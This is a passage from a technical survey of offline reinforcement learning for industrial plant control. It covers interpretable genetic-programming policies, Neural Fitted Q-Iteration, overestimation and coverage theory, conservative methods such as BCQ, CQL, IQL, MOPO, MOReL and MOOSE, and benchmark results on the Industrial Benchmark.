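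*Genetic programming* chooses the inputs and the form of the policy automatically. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (Hein, Udluft and Runkler, 2017) starts with random equations built from inputs, constants and simple operations. The algorithm scores each equation by rollouts on the model, then makes new ones by swapping parts between good equations and slightly changing their constants. For the Industrial Benchmark, it used 1,000 equations over 1,000 generations and tested each one from 100 starting points for 100 steps. That is about ten billion model steps, as many as PSO-P would use to choose 20,000 actions, or about six weeks of control on the heating network.

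The method also scores each equation's complexity, counting 1 point for an addition, 2 for a division and 5 for an "if". It returns the best policy for each level of complexity, so engineers can decide how much performance to give up for a simpler rule. For the mountain car, the simplest policy sets the force equal to the car's velocity, and this gets the car to the top.

Hein (2019), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Policies by Evolutionary Computation*, gives this policy for the Industrial Benchmark, with a complexity of 29:

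change in velocity = −v₄ − 0.96

change in gain = 0.41f₁ + f₄ − 0.59p + 0.77

change in shift = −4.05h₃ − h₄ + 2.26p + 0.9

Here v is velocity, f fatigue, h shift and p the setpoint. The subscripts give the age of a reading in steps, and each variable is measured in standard deviations from its average in the training data. The policy limits each result to the range −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest permitted move.

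Anyone with these averages can work out what the policy will do. The first line is zero when velocity is about 37, so velocity settles there at every setpoint. The third line steers shift towards about 52 at setpoint 50 and about 75 at setpoint 100, close to the best centres of 50 and 70. It always overshoots because it reacts to readings three and four steps old, so shift keeps swinging about 18 units either side of the centre in a cycle of roughly 15 steps. The swing is close to the best size of 20 units, but the cycle is too short. An engineer could also see from the second line that if the fatigue sensor stuck at a high reading, the policy would raise gain to its limit.

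Hein and colleagues also tried training a good policy network first and then fitting a short equation to its actions. On the mountain car, this worked about as well as scoring equations by their rollouts, but on the Industrial Benchmark the resulting policies were very poor. An equation can match the network closely on average and still be wrong in the few situations where the action matters most. Scoring by rollouts avoids this because such mistakes lower the predicted return.

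Hein compared the average penalties of all these policies on the fitted models and on the true simulators:

| | Cart-pole, model | Cart-pole, simulator | Industrial Benchmark, model | Industrial Benchmark, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search at every step | 1.25 | 4.20 | 5,835 | 6,029 |
| Policy network | 1.83 | 2.83 | 5,768 | 6,280 |
| Fuzzy rules, particle swarm | 1.82 | 2.69 | 5,633 | 6,134 |
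| Fuzzy rules, genetic programming | 1.81 | 2.80 | 5,580 | 6,030 |
| Equations | 1.88 | 2.71 | 5,660 | 6,150 |

On both simulators, the readable policies did better than the network. Hein suggests that the network had enough freedom to adapt to errors in the model, while short rules must focus on the most important effects. The Industrial Benchmark figures support this only weakly, because the penalties of the network and the readable policies both rose by 8 or 9% between model and simulator. The readable policies finished ahead mainly because they had already done better on the model. A particle swarm set the network's weights and probably did not find the best ones. Still, the table shows that readable policies need not perform worse than a network.

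Some evidence also comes from real equipment. Hein and colleagues built a cart-pole with cheap, noisy sensors and recorded about 17,000 transitions while a person drove the cart with a game pad. They fitted two networks to these data, then used genetic programming to find a one-line equation, which balanced the real pole at the first attempt. Hein also reports a test on a wind farm, where experts discussed the learned equations and selected some to run on the turbines. The selected equations matched the power output of policies that people could not interpret, though Hein gives no figures. The wind farm data came from deliberate exploration, so this test does not show how well the method would work with ordinary operating records.

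### Newer versions

Both approaches are still in use, but with different components. In predictive control, gradient-based solvers can replace the swarm. Adhau, Gros and Skogestad, in *Reinforcement Learning based MPC with Neural Dynamical Models*, fitted a recurrent network to 1,024 measurements from two connected water tanks and used such a solver to plan with it. They then applied reinforcement learning to the planner's cost function, because a planner with a wrong model can still choose the right actions if its cost makes up for the error. Let Q*(s, a) be the true long-term cost of action a under the best policy, V* the true cost from a state onwards, and ŝ′ the next state according to the model. If the planner uses the cost

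L(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(ŝ′)],

then the cost of an action plus the discounted cost of the predicted next state is exactly Q*(s, a), even if ŝ′ is wrong. The correction depends on Q*, though, which is a property of the real plant. Adhau and colleagues learn it as the controller runs, so it requires information that the original records may not contain.

Policy training has changed more. When a policy is trained through a frozen model, gradients can vanish over long rollouts. Many newer methods instead run many parallel rollouts with slightly random actions and make the actions from the better rollouts more likely. These methods need only the model's predictions, not its derivatives, but they take far more rollouts, so a fast model is a great advantage.

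Kaundinya and colleagues trained the policy for their soft robot arm in parallel rollouts on the small polynomial model. Training took 3 hours, and they estimate it would have taken 3 years on the arm itself. The finished policy ran 100 times a second, while predictive control with the same model ran 50 times a second. The policy also followed its targets with 20% less error, and the difference was clearest for the fastest movements. But 50 plans a second is still much faster than one every 8 seconds, so whether searching at every step is practical now depends largely on the size of the model.

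They repeated the training on their recurrent network and their transformer. Both resulting policies also reached a stable return on the models they were trained on, but they bent the real arm into extreme shapes and made it oscillate around the target.

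## Learning action values from the records without a model

Errors in a fitted model can ruin a policy, as they did for two of the three policies on the soft robot arm. *Model-free* methods instead learn the action values Q(s, a) directly from the batch, without a system model. The controller then takes the action with the highest value in each state and needs no rollouts. But the values can also be wrong, and the errors tend to be worst for actions that are missing from the batch.

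### Neural Fitted Q-Iteration

The action values of the best possible policy satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state s′. *Q-learning* turns this equation into an update rule. After each step of the plant, it moves the estimate of Q(s, a) slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

This works well if the values sit in a table. In a neural network, adjusting the weights for one state also changes the values of other states, often for the worse. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, reports that learning this way typically took tens of thousands of episodes. The method Riedmiller proposed instead, Neural Fitted Q-Iteration (NFQ), stores all transitions and trains on the whole set at once:

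1. Start with a network that has random weights.
2. For every entry in the batch, use the current network to compute the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
3. Train a network to output these targets, given s and a.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new network.

In the first round, the network learns little more than the immediate rewards, and each later round extends its values one step further ahead. On the Industrial Benchmark, a higher velocity affects the consumption reading 5 to 9 steps later, so the network needs about ten rounds before its values can reflect the full effect.

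The network can also be trained directly, in a single fit that makes both sides of the equation agree on every recorded transition, but this gives wrong values when the plant behaves randomly. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state worth −100 and to one worth −200. No single value for the action can match both outcomes, so training reduces the mismatch by pulling the values of the two next states together. *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that this distortion remains even with unlimited data. NFQ avoids it by holding the targets fixed during each fit. *Neural Rewards Regression for Near-optimal Policy Identification* (Schneegaß, Udluft and Martinetz) presents a network that can mix the two approaches. In tests on a simulated canoeist who earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall, settings close to the direct approach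 tended to produce policies that took too much risk.

NFQ can learn from very little data. In one of Riedmiller's experiments, the controller had to keep a pole upright. The batch came from random pushes, under which the pole fell after about six steps. With 200 of these episodes, or two minutes of real time, all 50 repetitions produced a controller that balanced the pole for the full five minutes of every test. With 50 episodes, 23 of the 50 repetitions produced such a controller.

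Learning action values is much harder when part of the state is hidden. Schneegaß and colleagues balanced a pole in 97% of their attempts using 1,000 observations. When they hid the speed at which the pole was falling, so that a recurrent network had to reconstruct it, the success rate was 5% with 1,000 observations and only 75% with 20,000.

Most of NFQ's results also come from training that kept adding new data, not from a fixed set of records. For the mountain car, Riedmiller collected new data with the current policy after every round of training. In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) write that people have almost always used NFQ with a growing batch, and that on real equipment they had to pick good controllers by hand from a series that varied in quality. Their modernised version uses a larger network and takes several past readings and actions as inputs. It learns more reliably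 on a real cart-pole built from industrial parts, but it still alternates between training and collecting another episode.

### How overestimates build up

New data matter so much because they correct a particular kind of error. Suppose a heating network is in a steady state in which the rule-based controller always runs the boiler on low, at a cost of 10 per step. With γ = 0.97, the true value of "low" is −10/(1 − 0.97), or about −333. The records never show what happens when the boiler is off. The network outputs a value for "off" anyway, and suppose this is always 5 higher than its value for "low". The target for "low" is then

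−10 + 0.97 × (Q(low) + 5),

because the maximum picks "off". Starting from the correct value, the estimates drift upwards:

| Rounds | Value of "low" | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −333 | 0 |
| 1 | −328 | 5 |
| 10 | −291 | 42 |
| 30 | −236 | 97 |
| 100 | −179 | 154 |
| Limit | −172 | 162 |

If every maximum is too high by e, an excess of b in one round becomes γ(b + e) in the next. This excess settles at γe/(1 − γ), which is about 162 for e = 5 and γ = 0.97. The estimate then understates the cost of running the boiler by almost half, although every reward in the records is correct, and the finished controller switches the boiler off.

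A controller learning on the plant would switch the boiler off once, measure the drop in tank temperature and lower the value of "off". A controller learning from a fixed batch can't run that test, so nothing lowers the value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced Batch-Constrained Q-learning, named this problem *extrapolation error* and noted that covering every state and action is implausible in any practical setting.

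Moderate errors are enough to produce an excess of 5. With 27 equally good actions whose estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5, the highest estimate is on average about 5 too high. The errors average out to zero, but taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. More data of the same kind shrink the errors for recorded actions but not for the others.

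The excess does harm because it differs between actions and can therefore change their ranking. In practice it is larger where data are scarce, so it draws the policy towards the situations the records cover least. A lower discount factor limits the excess (with γ = 0.9, it would settle at 45) but makes the controller give less weight to long-term results. With γ = 1, which the original NFQ used, the formula has no finite limit. Lange and colleagues recommend 0.98, partly because γ = 1 needs additional tricks to keep the values from diverging.

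*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) measured the effect on Atari video games, using data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy. The algorithms with the best scores also had the most stable value estimates.

### The result on the Industrial Benchmark

Hein and colleagues applied NFQ to the same 100,000 random transitions as their other methods. Over ten runs, its policies received an average reward of −170.66 per step, compared with −167.01 for the policy network and −159.84 for the search on the model. NFQ's best run reached −162.54 and its worst −173.36.

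Part of this gap comes from the limited actions and inputs given to NFQ and has little to do with overestimates. NFQ has to compare a finite list of actions, so Hein and colleagues allowed each of the three steerings only a full step down, no change or a full step up, giving 3³ = 27 combinations. Gain, for example, could move by 10 units or not at all. The network also received only the six current readings, while the system model used up to 30 steps of history. Hein and colleagues suggest adding more actions and a history of readings. Their best NFQ policy held shift steady at around 70 when it should have swung around that value.

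A more serious problem was that the policies improved for the first 30 to 40 rounds of training and then got worse. By round 200, the example policy that Hein and colleagues show could not control the benchmark at all. They had held back 10% of the data to check each fit, but this check measured only how well the network reproduced targets computed by the previous network.

To find a usable policy, they ran the policy from every round on their system model and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. The average of −170.66 is for these selected policies. Although NFQ is a model-free method, selecting a policy this way required a system model good enough to rank the candidates. Without one, an engineer would have to try them on the plant.

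Hein and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the decline, though they cite earlier studies that found the same thing. The batch came from random actions, so it included every type of action. Ordinary fitting errors may have been enough to cause the decline, since taking the maximum over 27 actions favours those whose values are overestimated. Records from a plant's default controller would be a harder case, because they could leave out some types of action.

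### What the records have to cover

Theorists have tried to establish how much data rules out such failures. Their main measure of coverage is the *concentrability ratio*. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the batch with state s and action a, and ν(s, a) the probability that a new policy is in that state and takes that action at some given step. The ratio C is the largest value of

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a)

over all states, actions, steps and policies. If some policy would spend 10% of its time at high velocity and low gain, and only 0.1% of the records are from there, C is at least 100. If the records contain nothing from there, C is infinite. Under the rule u = −0.8x, the records of plants A and B contain a single action for each deviation, so C is infinite for them too.

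Chen and Jiang prove that methods like NFQ find a nearly optimal policy if the number of records is of the order of

C × ln(N/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)⁴),

where N is the number of candidate value functions, δ the accepted chance of failure and ε the accepted loss as a fraction of the highest possible return. Doubling C doubles the data needed, and halving the loss quadruples them. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.97 multiplies them by more than 120. The formula describes the worst case, and with γ = 0.97 its last factor alone exceeds a million, so it is more useful for seeing what matters than for planning how much to record.

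The proof also assumes *completeness*, which means that for any function the network can represent, it can also represent the targets computed from that function. This condition is needed because NFQ fits a new set of targets in every round. It is stronger than *realizability*, which requires only that the network can represent the correct action values. A larger network does not necessarily help, because each additional function it can represent brings new targets that it must also represent. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer class of functions can violate completeness more severely.

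Chen and Jiang show that the coverage assumption cannot be dropped. In their example, every sequence of actions leads to a different final state, and one final state is slightly better than the rest. With 27 actions and ten steps there are about 200 trillion final states, so no batch of realistic size would reveal the best one, however well someone chose the data. Coverage therefore depends on the plant as well as the records, and it is much easier to achieve in a plant that keeps returning to the same few conditions.

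Chen and Jiang conjectured that realizability could not replace completeness, but could not prove it. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a related result for value functions that are weighted sums of d known features. They assumed that such sums can represent the values of every policy exactly, and that the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. Even so, estimating the value of a single policy over H steps can take about (d/2)ᴴ records. With ten features, that is about ten million records for ten steps and about 95 trillion for twenty. The estimation error can grow by a constant factor with each step back in time, so a small error at the end of a run can become very large by the start.

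Covering all features is a weaker condition than a small C, so the conjecture remained open for another year. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (not the 2020 tutorial of that name), then proved it. Their example has only two actions and two candidate value functions, and C is at most 16, yet any method needs a number of records that grows with the cube root of the number of states. A plant with continuous readings has no limit on its number of states. The difficulty comes from data about states that no policy can reach, which create misleading correlations with the states that matter. A batch can therefore be harder to learn from because it covers too much. A second version of the proof uses data from real runs and relies on states that are rare, rather than unreachable, at other times.

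Using a system model removes the need for a separate completeness assumption. Chen and Jiang prove that, with the same coverage, it is enough to start from a set of candidate models that includes the true plant, because each model determines its own action values and targets. However, the procedure in the proof is not a practical algorithm, and a network fitted to a turbine's logs will rarely match the turbine exactly.

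### Covering one good policy

All of this assumes that the batch covers every policy, including absurd ones, but plant records never do. They may well cover one good policy, such as a slightly improved version of the existing controller, and *pessimism* makes it possible to learn from such partial coverage.

Suppose an engineer has three candidate controllers. The records show that the existing one earns between −222 and −218 per step. A modified version stays within the recorded conditions, and every value function that fits the data puts it between −210 and −200. A third controller would run the plant in conditions the records don't cover, and its estimates range from −260 to −120. Ordinary Q-learning tends to favour the third because its highest estimate is −120. A pessimistic method compares the lowest estimate for each controller and chooses the second.

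*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a guarantee for this approach without requiring the data to cover all policies. Roughly, the chosen policy is about as good as any policy that the data cover well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out that this guarantee can be useful even if the data do not cover the best policy well.

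These proofs require the network to represent the values of each candidate policy. Many practical methods, like NFQ, are designed to learn only the values of the best one. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that realizability, completeness and coverage of the best policy are still not enough for these methods.

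In their example, the first action sends the plant down one of two routes. One ends in a state where the recorded action is the best, and the other in a state where the best action is one of two that nobody recorded. A safe controller has to take the first route. But the records consist of separate transitions, and both routes pass through so many intermediate states that hardly any appears in the data twice, so a learner can't work out which first action leads where. Knowing the correct values doesn't help, because they are the same on both routes. Records of complete runs don't solve the problem either if the runs are long.

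Liu and colleagues also identify conditions that make learning possible again. A condition such as completeness must hold, and either the best action must be clearly better than the second best in every state or the objective must penalize departures from a reference policy.

| Data cover | Network can represent | Enough to learn a good policy? |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | Best action values and all targets | Yes (Chen and Jiang) |
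| All policies | Best action values only | Not in general (Foster and colleagues) |
| All features | Values of every policy | Not in general (Wang and colleagues) |
| One good policy | Values and targets of each candidate policy | Yes, with pessimism |
| The best policy | Best action values and all targets | Only with further conditions (Liu and colleagues) |

### Three ways to restrain the values

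Most practical methods try to prevent the maximum action value from falling on an unrecorded action. Steege, Hartmann and colleagues made an early attempt in *Reinforcement Learning Based Neural Controllers for Dynamic Processes without Exploration* (2010), training NFQ on recorded examples together with artificial data. Three later methods have become standard.

*Batch-Constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) trains a second network to imitate the behaviour policy. In each state, this network proposes actions similar to the recorded ones, and BCQ takes the maximum over only these proposals, with small adjustments. In the boiler example, the network would never propose "off", so the target for "low" would be −10 + 0.97 × Q(low), and the value would stay at the correct −333. On the Atari games, a version of BCQ for discrete actions did better than all the earlier algorithms.

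*Conservative Q-Learning* (CQL) keeps all actions in the maximum but changes the training error. In its usual form for discrete actions, it adds a penalty proportional to

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action),

where the sum runs over all actions. If "off" has a value of −328 and "low" −333, the penalty is about 5, the amount by which the unrecorded action exceeds the recorded one. Training then pushes "off" down and "low" up. Once "off" is 5 below "low", the penalty is less than 0.01 and has almost no further effect.

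*Implicit Q-Learning* (IQL) never evaluates the network on unrecorded actions. It estimates a value V(s) for each state from the recorded actions and uses r + γV(s′) as the target. A plain average would give the value of the old controller, so IQL gives more weight to the better actions. Suppose that in similar states, operators chose an action worth −340 and one worth −320 equally often. The average is −330. If errors from action values above V(s) count nine times as much as errors from those below it, V(s) becomes −322, and with 99 times the weight, −320.2. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, favouring those with values above V(s).

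Because all three methods stay with the recorded actions, their reward will also stay near the old controller's. With records of BurnSim's backup rule, that is about 0.73 per step, although 1.166 is possible.

Underestimates from too much caution can also accumulate. If a penalty makes every maximum 5 too low, the values fall by 162, by the same arithmetic as before. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a penalty can treat a good action as unreliable merely because it is too rare in the records. The penalty can also lower the values of neighbouring actions that the data do support.

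### Less tuning and finer constraints

The right amount of caution depends on the batch of data, and researchers usually find it by trying several settings and testing the resulting policies on a simulator. A plant may have no simulator, so much of the recent work tries to set the amount of caution from the data.

*Quantile Q-Learning* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that imitates recorded actions, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/β). The weights are very sensitive to the temperature β. An action whose Q is 20 above V gets a weight of about 7 if β is 10, but about 485 million if β is 1, and the policy then copies only a handful of examples. Gao and colleagues estimate β separately for each state from the distance between two quantiles of the action values (roughly the 63rd and 83rd percentiles). The estimate relies on an assumption about how the errors in the values are distributed.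 With all other settings kept the same across data sets, their method matched or beat other methods that had been tuned for each one. The method they started from sometimes performed much worse without such tuning.

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, adjust how closely the new policy follows the old controller. Suppose two actions have equal values, and the old controller chose one in 90% of cases and the other in 10%. At one end of a scale, the new policy treats the two alike, because both appear in the records. In the middle, it keeps the proportions of 90 to 10. Towards the other end, it almost always picks the more common action, which is close to pure imitation. The algorithm moves along this scale during training until the new policy's actions are, on average, likely enough under the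 old controller, though it still needs a threshold for "likely enough".

Dong and colleagues use the old controller's own action values as an anchor. These are safer to estimate, because they require no maximum over unrecorded actions. In each round, they add

η × (Q of the old controller − current Q)

to the target. In the boiler example with η = 0.1, the excess would settle at about 37 instead of 162. But a real improvement of 162 would shrink to 37 as well, so the correction makes the values more cautious without showing which gains are real.

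They also represent the old controller with a diffusion model. This type of network, which many image generators use, can reproduce several distinct habits. If one operator opens a valve in some situation and another closes it, a simpler network might learn to leave it half open, which neither operator did.

All three teams tested their methods on D4RL, a standard collection of data sets, many from simulated robots. Gao and colleagues and Han and colleagues also used NeoRL2, which adds difficulties such as long delays and safety limits. Success on these benchmarks is encouraging, but neither involves a real industrial plant.

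### What can be inferred from the records

If the batch contains everything the old controller reacted to, and the plant has not changed since, model-free methods can reasonably infer:

- how well the old controller performs in the conditions it often met;
- which of two actions is better in a given situation, if the records contain many examples of both;
- how to combine the good parts of different runs, such as one shift's start-up and another's steady operation, if the runs pass through similar states;
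- a policy about as good as the best one the data cover, if the method is pessimistic and the network meets the conditions of the proofs.

They cannot infer:

- the value of an action that nobody took in similar conditions, even though the network will output a number for it;
- whether a much better way of running the plant exists outside the recorded range;
- the true effect of an action when a hidden cause influenced both the action and the outcome;
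- whether the network satisfies completeness, since a good fit to one round's targets says nothing about all the others;
- how good the finished policy is, because its own action values contain the errors that led to its choices.

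## Keeping a model-trained controller within the recorded range

Training a policy on a system model, much like Q-learning on a fixed batch, steers the policy towards overly optimistic predictions. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such a policy can perform very poorly on the real system even when it does very well on the model.

### How training finds a model's mistakes

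Suppose the running cost of a machine depends on its speed v, which can be anything from 0 to 100:

cost = 100 + 0.1(v − 50)².

The best speed is 50, but the records only cover speeds from 40 to 50. A straight line fits them quite well, with an error of at most 1.7. Beyond 50 the line keeps falling, so at full speed it predicts a cost of 48 when the true cost is 350. A policy trained on this model will run the machine at full speed, because every increase lowers the predicted cost.

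A straight line is a crude model, but many neural networks also extrapolate in straight lines far from their data. The model can overestimate the results of the chosen actions even if it is not too optimistic on average, because training selects the actions whose errors happen to be favourable, as the maximum does in Q-learning.

One simple precaution is to limit the model's predictions to the range of values in the batch. In the example, the predicted cost could then never fall below 100. This removes the reward for going to full speed but does not discourage it, because every speed above about 48 now has the same predicted cost.

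### Penalising uncertainty

A better precaution is to make the policy pay for entering situations where the model is unreliable. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues published in 2020, trains several networks, each of which predicts an average and a spread for the next state. It then lowers the predicted reward r̂ by the largest of these spreads:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − c × maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s, a)‖,

where Σᵢ is the spread according to network i, and c sets the strength of the penalty. At full speed, the machine's predicted reward is −48. If the largest spread there is 80 and c is 1, the reward drops to −128, which is worse than the −100 available at speed 50.

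MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, draws a boundary instead. It treats a state and action as unknown if any two of its networks disagree by more than a threshold:

maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ > threshold.

MOReL ends a simulated rollout with a large penalty when it leaves the recorded range. On a plant where every step has a negative reward, this penalty is essential because a policy could otherwise improve its return by ending rollouts early. The penalty is meant to be too large for any predicted gain to outweigh, whereas under MOPO a large enough predicted gain can outweigh the penalty.

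On noisy plants, MOPO's penalty can be large even where data are plentiful, because the predicted spread includes the plant's own randomness. On the Industrial Benchmark, for instance, consumption readings are noisiest when consumption is high, and collecting more records won't reduce that noise.

Depeweg and colleagues separated noise from ignorance in 2017 using *Bayesian neural networks*. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights W instead of a single value for each, so it represents many networks that all fit the records. The variance of a prediction then splits into two parts:

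Var(s′) = Var_W(E[s′ | W]) + E_W(Var[s′ | W]).

The first part measures how far the plausible networks disagree about the average outcome, and more data would reduce it. The second is the noise that would remain even if the right weights were known.

Suppose four equally plausible networks all predict a fatigue of 50, with a noise variance of 100. In another situation they predict 40, 45, 55 and 60, each with a noise variance of 37.5. The total variance is 100 in both cases, but in the second case 62.5 of it comes from ignorance. Depeweg and colleagues give the two parts separate weights in the policy's objective:

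penalty = √(w₁² × ignorance + w₂² × noise).

Raising w₁ keeps the policy close to what the records support, and raising w₂ favours steady operation.

### Preparing for the worst plausible plant

Penalties based on an ensemble are rules of thumb without a formal guarantee, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out. They train the policy against the worst model that still fits the records:

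maximise over π the minimum over m in M of J(π, m).

Here J(π, m) is the return of policy π on model m. The set M contains every model whose predictions on the batch are, on average, close enough to those of the best-fitting model. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return and the model to lower it.

Plants A and B from the earlier example show what this does. Their records fit every model with a = 0.5 + 0.8b, and under a new rule u = −kx these models give

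x′ = (0.5 + (0.8 − k)b)x.

For any k other than 0.8, some value of b makes deviations grow without limit, so if nothing is known about b, the best worst-case policy is the old controller. If the engineers know from physics that b lies between 0.5 and 1, the best choice is a k of about 1.47. This shrinks each deviation to at most 17% of its size per step on either plant, compared with 50% under the old rule. The improvement comes from the engineers' knowledge, since the records are the same in both cases.

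Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse their policy can perform than any policy that the batch covers well, provided the true plant is in M. A small M may exclude the true plant, while a large M makes the policy more cautious. They report leading results on simulated robots with added noise and on three tokamak control tasks.

### Penalising what the records do not contain

Networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In the speed example, four networks could all continue the falling line and predict a cost near 48, so comparing their predictions would not reveal the error. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler of Siemens therefore developed MOOSE, a method that directly measures how much a situation differs from the batch.

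MOOSE uses an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. Trained on the recorded states and actions, it learns how they usually go together. It should reconstruct familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a penalty. With xₜ for the state and action at step t of a rollout, and x̃ₜ for the reconstruction, the total penalty is

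P = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̃ₜ‖².

MOOSE also estimates the return cautiously. It runs the policy on four system models and takes the midpoint between their average and their lowest result:

R = ½ × (lowest return) + ½ × (average return).

If the four models predict returns of −70, −72, −74 and −90, the average is −76.5 and R is −83.25. Policy training then minimises

loss = −λR + (1 − λ)P,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the return counts against the penalty.

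Unlike a method that imitates the old controller, MOOSE can always use the better setting, at no extra penalty, where operators chose different settings in the same situation. It also penalises unfamiliar states, so a policy can't drift out of the recorded range through small steps that each look normal.

The method assumes that the model's errors are smaller where the data are denser. This assumption is reasonable for gaps in the records but fails for hidden causes, such as the factory's open doors. Hours with the boiler on would resemble the autoencoder's training data, so the penalty would not correct the model's error.

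### Sixteen batches from the Industrial Benchmark

Swazinna and colleagues tested MOOSE on 16 batches of 100,000 steps each, all with the setpoint fixed at 70. Fifteen batches came from three controllers, each run with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of its actions replaced by random ones. The *bad* controller steered towards a fixed point chosen to perform terribly, and the *mediocre* one steered towards a more sensible fixed point, as a human operator might advise. The *optimized* controller was a small policy from earlier work by Hein, Udluft and Runkler. The sixteenth batch used only random actions.

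MOOSE was compared with the model-free methods BCQ, BEAR and BRAC, which also restrain the policy. The reported figure is the 10th percentile of performance, the level that 90% of the policies exceed, calculated from all the policies in the last tenth of training over ten repetitions. This is more useful for a plant than the average, because an engineer with no reliable way to pick the best policy may well end up with one of the worse ones.

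The table shows MOOSE's score next to that of the best model-free method for each batch. Higher (less negative) is better.

| Random actions | Bad: MOOSE | Bad: best other | Mediocre: MOOSE | Mediocre: best other | Optimized: MOOSE | Optimized: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −322.4 | −266.4 | −82.95 | −103.3 | −59.72 | −60.12 |
| 20% | −125.9 | −180.3 | −77.07 | −77.14 | −60.35 | −60.86 |
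| 40% | −108.6 | −129.4 | −75.1 | −72.71 | −60.81 | −62.71 |
| 60% | −90.26 | −98.3 | −70.53 | −75.86 | −62.07 | −63.56 |
| 80% | −73.29 | −87.08 | −68.66 | −99.75 | −62.74 | −62.99 |

On the completely random batch, MOOSE scored −64.27 and the next best method −66.31. Overall, MOOSE came first on 14 of the 16 batches, although some of its leads were tiny. DDPG, which has no protection against extrapolation, did much worse, scoring about −960 on every batch from the mediocre controller and −178 on the random one.

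The first row shows most clearly that a penalty can't make up for variation missing from the data. With data from the bad controller alone, MOOSE scored −322.4, and the other methods did little better. A controller that always steers to the same point produces records of only that point and the way there. A penalty for leaving the records then keeps the new policy close to bad operation, while a weaker penalty would let it move into conditions the data don't cover. Making one action in five random raised the score to −125.9, a far bigger gain than any difference between the algorithms on that batch.

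Random actions help less when the existing controller is good. With the optimized controller, MOOSE's score fell slightly, from −59.72 to −62.74, as the share of random actions rose. The best batch came from a good controller with no exploration, but Hein and colleagues had found that controller using models trained on data collected with heavy exploration.

The comparison does not show how much of MOOSE's lead is due to its penalty, because Swazinna and colleagues did not test the same method without one. They also gave MOOSE's models the known rule for how actions change the steerings, which the model-free methods could not use. MOOSE came first on two of three simulated robots and third on the other.

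### How strong should the penalty be?

Swazinna and colleagues put the return and the penalty on a comparable scale, then set λ to 0.01 in all their experiments, which gives the penalty 99 times the weight of the return. They did not tune λ because they could not determine from the batch alone how close to the data the controller needed to stay, and they considered a cautious setting the only practical option.

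Too much and too little caution are hard to tell apart before the policy runs. A policy that stays at speed 50 and one that goes to 60 both have a predicted return, but the records contain nothing at 60 to check the second prediction against. Engineers can compare how the policy's actions change with λ, and they may know from outside the batch that 60 is mechanically harmless.

In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler leave the choice to the operator. They train a single policy π(s, λ) that takes λ as an additional input, and during training they vary λ so that the policy learns a whole range of behaviour. The objective is roughly

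λ × return − (1 − λ) × distance from the old controller's actions.

At λ = 0, the policy imitates the old controller. The operator starts there, raises λ in small steps while the plant is running, and lowers it if performance gets worse or the behaviour becomes unfamiliar. Changing λ does not require retraining.

This replaces a guess with evidence from the plant, but it works best when problems develop gradually but can be detected quickly. On a column that takes hours to settle, an operator would have to wait hours before each new step. BurnSim is a harder case because the reward keeps rising until after the turbine can no longer recover.

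### The case against conservatism

All of these methods make the controller avoid actions that the recorded data doesn't cover well. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is sometimes a mistake. It gives an example similar to choosing between two slot machines. The data contains only plays on the first machine, which pays out half the time. A policy with a strong uncertainty penalty will always play the first machine, even if the second is much better.

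Ni and colleagues maximise the average return over all plausible models instead of guarding against the bad ones. They also give the policy a memory, so that it can try an unknown option and adapt to the results. Suppose one slot machine is known to pay out 50% of the time and a second machine's odds are unknown. Out of 100 plays, the policy tries the second machine 10 times, then settles on whichever machine seems better. If the second machine pays out 20% of the time, the policy wins about 47 times instead of the 50 expected from playing only the first. If the second machine pays out 80% of the time, the policy wins about 80 times.

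Their algorithm, NEUBAY, applies this idea to control problems. Without a penalty, it needs another way to prevent overestimated values, and for this it uses long rollouts. The estimated return of an H-step rollout is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ,

where Q is the learned value of the state and action at the end. Any error in Q is multiplied by γᴴ. With γ = 0.97, 86% of it remains after 5 steps but only 5% after 100. Long rollouts thus shift the estimate from the value function to the model's predicted rewards.

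This goes against the usual advice to keep rollouts short because the model's errors accumulate. NEUBAY limits these errors in three ways:

- It uses 100 networks and keeps the same one for a whole rollout.
- It normalises values inside each network, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step.
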